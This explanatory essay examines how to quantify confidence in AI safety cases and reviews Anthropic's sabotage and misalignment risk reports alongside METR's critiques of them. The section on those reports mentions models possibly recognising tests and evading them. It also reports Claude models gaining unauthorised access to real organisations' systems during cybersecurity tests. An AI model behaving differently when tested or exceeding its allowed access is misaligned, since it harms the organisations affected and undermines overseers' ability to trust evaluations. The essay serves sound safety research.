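Suppose a full safety case has thirty necessary claims, each 95% likely to be true. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The cautious method subtracts the total doubt from 100%, and thirty doubts of 5% total 150%, so it gives zero. With ten such claims, the two methods give 60% and 50%. A developer who writes down twenty assumptions that a less careful one leaves unstated therefore gets a much lower score for the same system. To reach 95% with thirty claims, each would have to be about 99.8% likely.

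A score of 21% is the probability that every step of the argument holds. It does not imply a 79% chance that the system is dangerous, because the system may be safe even if a step fails. If the system has a 90% chance of being safe in that case, the overall probability that it is safe is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.9, or about 92%. As in Ord and colleagues' calculation for flawed arguments, the result depends mostly on how likely the system is to be safe if the argument is wrong.

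Barrett and colleagues think a completed version of the cyber case could easily score close to zero. They conclude that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument, but not as a trusted measure of confidence in it. For example, new kinds of attack have sometimes gone undetected for weeks, which is one objection to the cyber case. If answering it raised the first figure in the table from 60% to 85%, the total would rise from 17% to 25%. Another objection is that managers might ignore the shutdown plan under commercial pressure, and answering that one would raise the total only to 20%.

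Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers could support a claim with several kinds of evidence, or make the top claim itself a probability, such as a limit on the chance of losses above a stated amount. They also recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws, since people who build a safety case want it to succeed. An external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues suspect that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators is a more realistic goal than an agreed number.

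### How the claims fit together

The multiplying and adding rules came from *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and judging safety cases. Its creators, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, had each worked with Bev Littlewood on two-legged arguments or two-channel systems. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use.

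In Assurance 2.0, an argument must pass two checks before anyone calculates a number. Reviewers first check that each claim follows logically from the claims and side-claims below it. They then look for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might fail. A defeater can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or show that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. Until someone refutes the defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above that one count as unsupported. If the defeater turns out to be right, the developer has to change the system or the argument.

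Some doubts will remain, and the developer can accept one only after showing that being wrong about it would pose very little risk. Small doubts can also add up. For example, people may have to review warnings about a program by hand if an automatic checker cannot settle them. Bloomfield and Rushby say ten such warnings might be acceptable, but not a hundred. Assessors can leave doubts they have shown to be negligible out of the calculation, or include them with a probability.

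This is harder to apply to the cyber case. Barrett and colleagues point out that its fallback depends on detecting attacks nobody has imagined, so nobody can say how much harm a missed attack would do.

In the new method, the formula depends on why a conclusion rests on several claims. The table applies Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas to thirty claims at 95%.

| How the thirty claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
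|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 − 30 × 0.05, or zero if negative | at least 0% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.95³⁰ | 21% |
| Each builds on the ones before, and is 99.5% likely if they hold | 0.95 × 0.995²⁹ | 82% |
| Each covers a different situation of equal weight | average | 95% |
| Each removes the same doubts about the whole conclusion | highest value | 95% |
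| Each removes doubts about the whole conclusion independently | 1 − 0.05³⁰ | almost 100% |

The same thirty numbers can produce anything from no confidence to near certainty, depending on how the claims are related. Careful arguments therefore don't always score badly, as some have complained, but this doesn't help an argument in which every step is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the seven-day example and concluded that multiplying was right there, because each step depends on the one before. They got 21.8%, but they left out the side-claim about delays. Including it brings the figure back down to 17%.

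The formula for different situations overstates confidence in some claims. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence that the system can handle them is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The formula gives the weighted average, 90.5%, which is right for a system that will face only one of these situations. A system in use for years will probably face all three, and if the three judgements are independent, the chance that it can handle them all is only 68%.

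The formula for independent support also needs care, because it can overstate confidence. In another example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5%. But if the assessor was already 90% confident before seeing either result, the analysis has added nothing, and the combined confidence should still be 95%. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers check separately how well each piece of evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one, which should catch this mistake.

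Bloomfield and Rushby next multiply the 99.5% by their 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are different enough. The result, 89.5%, is lower than for testing alone. This is too low if the only worry is that the two methods overlap, because testing would still provide 95%. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, whose study for NASA examined a dozen earlier methods and found that all of them could give implausible results. Averaging, for example, can hide a terrible claim among good ones, since nineteen claims at 99% and one at 10% average about 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a claim that weak would already have failed the logical stage. This is fair for a claim at 10%, but Barrett and colleagues found no rule for how strong the evidence must be before reviewers accept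 a claim as true, so much still depends on the reviewers' unquantified judgement.

### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic pooled evidence about what Claude Opus 4 could do, how it behaved, and the formal and informal safeguards around it, and judged the risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. In a second report in February 2026, Anthropic reached almost the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6.

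METR (2026) agreed with the second verdict but had doubts about the argument for it. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It considered several of the supporting claims weak unless backed by further analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

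Anthropic arranged its August 2026 report on misalignment as eight main claims. The third is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four lines of support each have a weaker verdict:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models ("unlikely");
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial ("somewhat unlikely");
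- the particular training processes behind these models ("somewhat unlikely");
- the alignment assessment ("unlikely").

None of the main claims or their subclaims is a theorem. The closest to theory is the seventh claim, that the threat modelling (an analysis of how a model could cause a catastrophe) is sufficient. None of them resembles the theoretical support that Buhl and colleagues wanted from debate.

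Moving from four weaker verdicts to "very unlikely" is reasonable only if the four lines fail for different reasons. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the doubts are independent, multiplying them gives 0.2%. But the first and last lines both depend on Anthropic's ability to recognise misalignment. If its tests cannot detect a certain kind of misalignment, earlier models may have had it too. Counting those two lines as one raises the figure to 1.4%, and if all four lines share the same doubts, it is 15%. "Very unlikely" could describe 0.2% or 1.4%, but hardly 15%.

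The overall verdict has since worsened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic says it became less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. This search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered the omission only while collecting material to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million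 transcripts found no other cases as serious.

The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose clean record in public use had reassured METR in March. It happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR. But it shows that the value of a clean record, like that of a history of failed attacks on an encryption scheme, depends on how thoroughly people looked for problems.

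The outside reviews have also had limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but had not requested one for the August report, and recommends that it do so next time.

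Reviews can still change a report. METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, one of the original and one that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make.

### What established safety practice would add

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that alignment researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the case early in development and revise it until the system goes out of service, whereas alignment researchers mostly write one after development to justify a release. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not just because they don't crash in tests.

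Established safety practice starts with a list of hazards. Engineers remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest, and a named person accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, the record of this process would cover choices about training data as well as the final tests. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this record, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

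Some alignment researchers count only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as hazards. Feakins and colleagues also criticise this choice, asking whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. An ordinary hazard log would include it even if the potential harm were much smaller.

Another criticism is that the template Barrett and colleagues used goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, with no argument connecting the two. The seven-day fallback is an attempt to supply that argument, and the low score shows how much the template left unstated.

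The criticism about timing applies only partly to Anthropic, because one claim in its August report is about how the models were trained. Feakins and colleagues also concede that many quantitative methods from other industries may not work for frontier AI. Their example, which covers deceptive alignment and weapons capabilities, shows how to lay out an argument but does not test whether the evidence is strong enough.

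*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes a pilot study of the research that safety cases cite. None of the ten alignment papers in the study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its own central claim. Nine discussed the limits of their findings, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

The pilot suggests that independent checks are uncommon, but it does not establish how uncommon. None of the ten papers cited independent verification, yet the true share could be as high as 27.8%, the upper end of Navaie's 95% interval. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody has checked the coding. The measure also excludes checks that other researchers carry out after publication, which a paper cannot cite. Navaie plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

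Navaie proposes eight norms for alignment research. Among other things, researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures, publish critical reviews alongside their papers and keep a running list of uncertainties. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to refute it. Navaie also recommends that methods for combining expert judgements give more weight to people who do well on questions with known answers. Barrett and colleagues weighted the experts on their panel by consistency, which is a weaker reason to trust them. The norms would make research easier to check, but Navaie does not claim that following them would show a system to be safe.

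### Numbers or words?

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each going wrong. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, advisers said the plan had a "fair chance", and people understood the phrase differently. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that greatly understated the risk.

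Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety case practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce varied evidence to a single value. The thirty-claim example supports this doubt, since the score of 21% looks precise but depends almost entirely on assuming that the claims are independent.

Numbers are more useful for finding which part of an argument matters. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with invented probabilities, in which software passes its tests 98.5% of the time if it is correct and 33% of the time if it is not. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 3. The main problem is the oracle that judges the tests. If developers first make sure the specification is easy to test, the ratio rises to about 7.5. A reviewer can learn from this that the oracle needs attention, even if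 the probabilities are inaccurate.

A developer could therefore publish a range and say what would move the result within it. With the invented values above, the range for Anthropic's claim about undetected misalignment would run from 0.2% to 15%, which is wide enough that reviewers would know to investigate how far the four lines of support overlap. They could miss that question if the developer wrote only "very unlikely", because two readers can accept that phrase while one has 0.2% in mind and the other 10%.

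Numbers would also let outsiders check how a developer responds to bad news. Suppose a developer puts the chance of severe undetected misalignment at 2%, and says in advance that a serious incident in testing would be four times as likely with such misalignment as without it. After such an incident, the figure should rise to about 7.5%, and a reader could compare that with the developer's next report. If the developer instead changed its verdict from "very low" to "low", outsiders couldn't tell whether the change was large enough.
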